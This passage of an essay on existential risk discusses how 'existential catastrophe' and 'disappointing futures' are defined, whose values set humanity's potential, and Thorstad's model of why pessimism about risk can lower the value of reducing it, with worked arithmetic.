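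Critics of Bostrom's usage add that a war is "existential" for a country if it might destroy the country, not if it might limit its growth. Defenders answer that the term was always meant to cover the loss of most of what humanity could have had, and that its meaning shouldn't vary with each speaker's forecast. Greaves has some sympathy for the critics, but thinks their point is a reason to rename the broad concept, not to abandon it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when one means that, which would prevent much of the confusion.

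Some effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) use a milder term, "disappointing future", for a future without extinction, collapse or tyranny in which civilisation still never comes near its potential. It needn't involve AI. Humanity might abolish poverty, settle at about ten billion people and stay on Earth until the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If spreading through the galaxy would have created a trillion times as many happy lives, and each life adds equal value, this peaceful future and immediate extinction differ by about a trillionth of the possible value.

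It is strange to call a billion years of peace and plenty a catastrophe, though "disappointing" is too weak a word for a loss of that size. The arithmetic is sound if value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives. People who can't believe the conclusion will probably question that assumption.

### Whose idea of potential?

The assumption that more is always proportionally better belongs to a particular moral outlook, and critics can object that people who speak of lost potential present their own group's values as humanity's. A commenter on Nesov's post asks why anyone should expect intelligent beings always to want more resources, when most wisdom traditions recommend balance and freedom from want. Someone in one of those traditions might think the small, contented future lacks nothing.

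Cotton-Barratt and Ord keep their definition neutral by letting "value" stand for whatever we care about and want in the world. Someone who values enormous populations and someone who values simple village life can both accept the definition but disagree about which events are catastrophes. Greaves points out that people who accept it may not even agree about extinction. Some philosophers give so much weight to suffering, or to the harm that people do to animals, that they doubt whether humanity's early end would be bad.

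The disagreement can affect whether a future has positive or negative value, as well as how much. On the total view in population ethics, a future's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the best possible future could be a vast population of modestly happy beings. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and subtracts value if it falls below that level. Happy but very brief lives could fall below it, so a future full of them could have negative value.

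MacAskill replies that we shouldn't commit now to any picture of the best future, because we have almost no idea what it would be like. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still guide itself towards the best outcome. People with quite different ideals could regret losing this condition, so it is a less partisan standard than a universe full of happy minds. It still isn't neutral, because someone who thinks they already know how everyone should live has little reason to keep the options open.

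The objection weakens the largest figures, but it doesn't refute the claim about massive failure, since calling any outcome good or bad relies on some values. On most moral views, we can call the mess inadequate if people in it lack things that everyone needs. But the claim that it has lost 99.999% of what was possible depends on a view about numbers of lives that many people reject, and a speaker who relies on that view ought to say so.

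### Does a grim forecast reduce what is at stake?

People who expect a mess often think that humanity is in great danger, and they may take this as evidence that a vast amount depends on what we do. David Thorstad argues that it can be evidence for the opposite. In Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he develops a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If we multiply the value of each century by the chance of surviving through it and add up the results, the future is worth

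*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, this is only 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999*v*.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, we add 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving is worth 5*v* (this century, plus a future worth 4*v*), so we gain 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2%, we add only 0.2 points, but surviving is worth 50*v*, so we again gain 0.1*v*. The gain is the same because a higher risk leaves more to remove, but surviving is worth proportionally less. An equal absolute reduction, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

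Pessimists can avoid this result by assuming that the danger will soon pass. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v* if the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, but only 0.4*v* if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries. The paper compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

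We can put the dispute about failure into the same terms. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for ever in the mess, which is then worth 4*v*, and at 0.1% in the best future, which is then worth 999*v*. If the best future has a probability of 0.001 and the mess has the rest, the expected value is about 5*v*. Losing the chance of the best future costs about 20% of that, which is well below Greaves's thresholds. If the risk in the best future is instead one in a million per century, that future is worth almost 1,000,000*v*, and losing the chance of it costs more than 99% of the expected value. So a pessimist can say that humanity would lose a massive amount in expectation only by assuming that the best future would be extremely safe.

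The model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it leaves out futures in which humanity survives but achieves only a small fraction of what it could have. Thorstad says in a footnote that dropping this assumption would not make reducing the risk more important, but he doesn't work through the cases. He also sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. His results concern the value of *reducing* risk, which can be small even when the difference between the outcomes is enormous. In the last example, cutting this century's risk in the mess by a tenth gains only 0.1*v*, even though the best future is better by almost a million centuries' worth of value.
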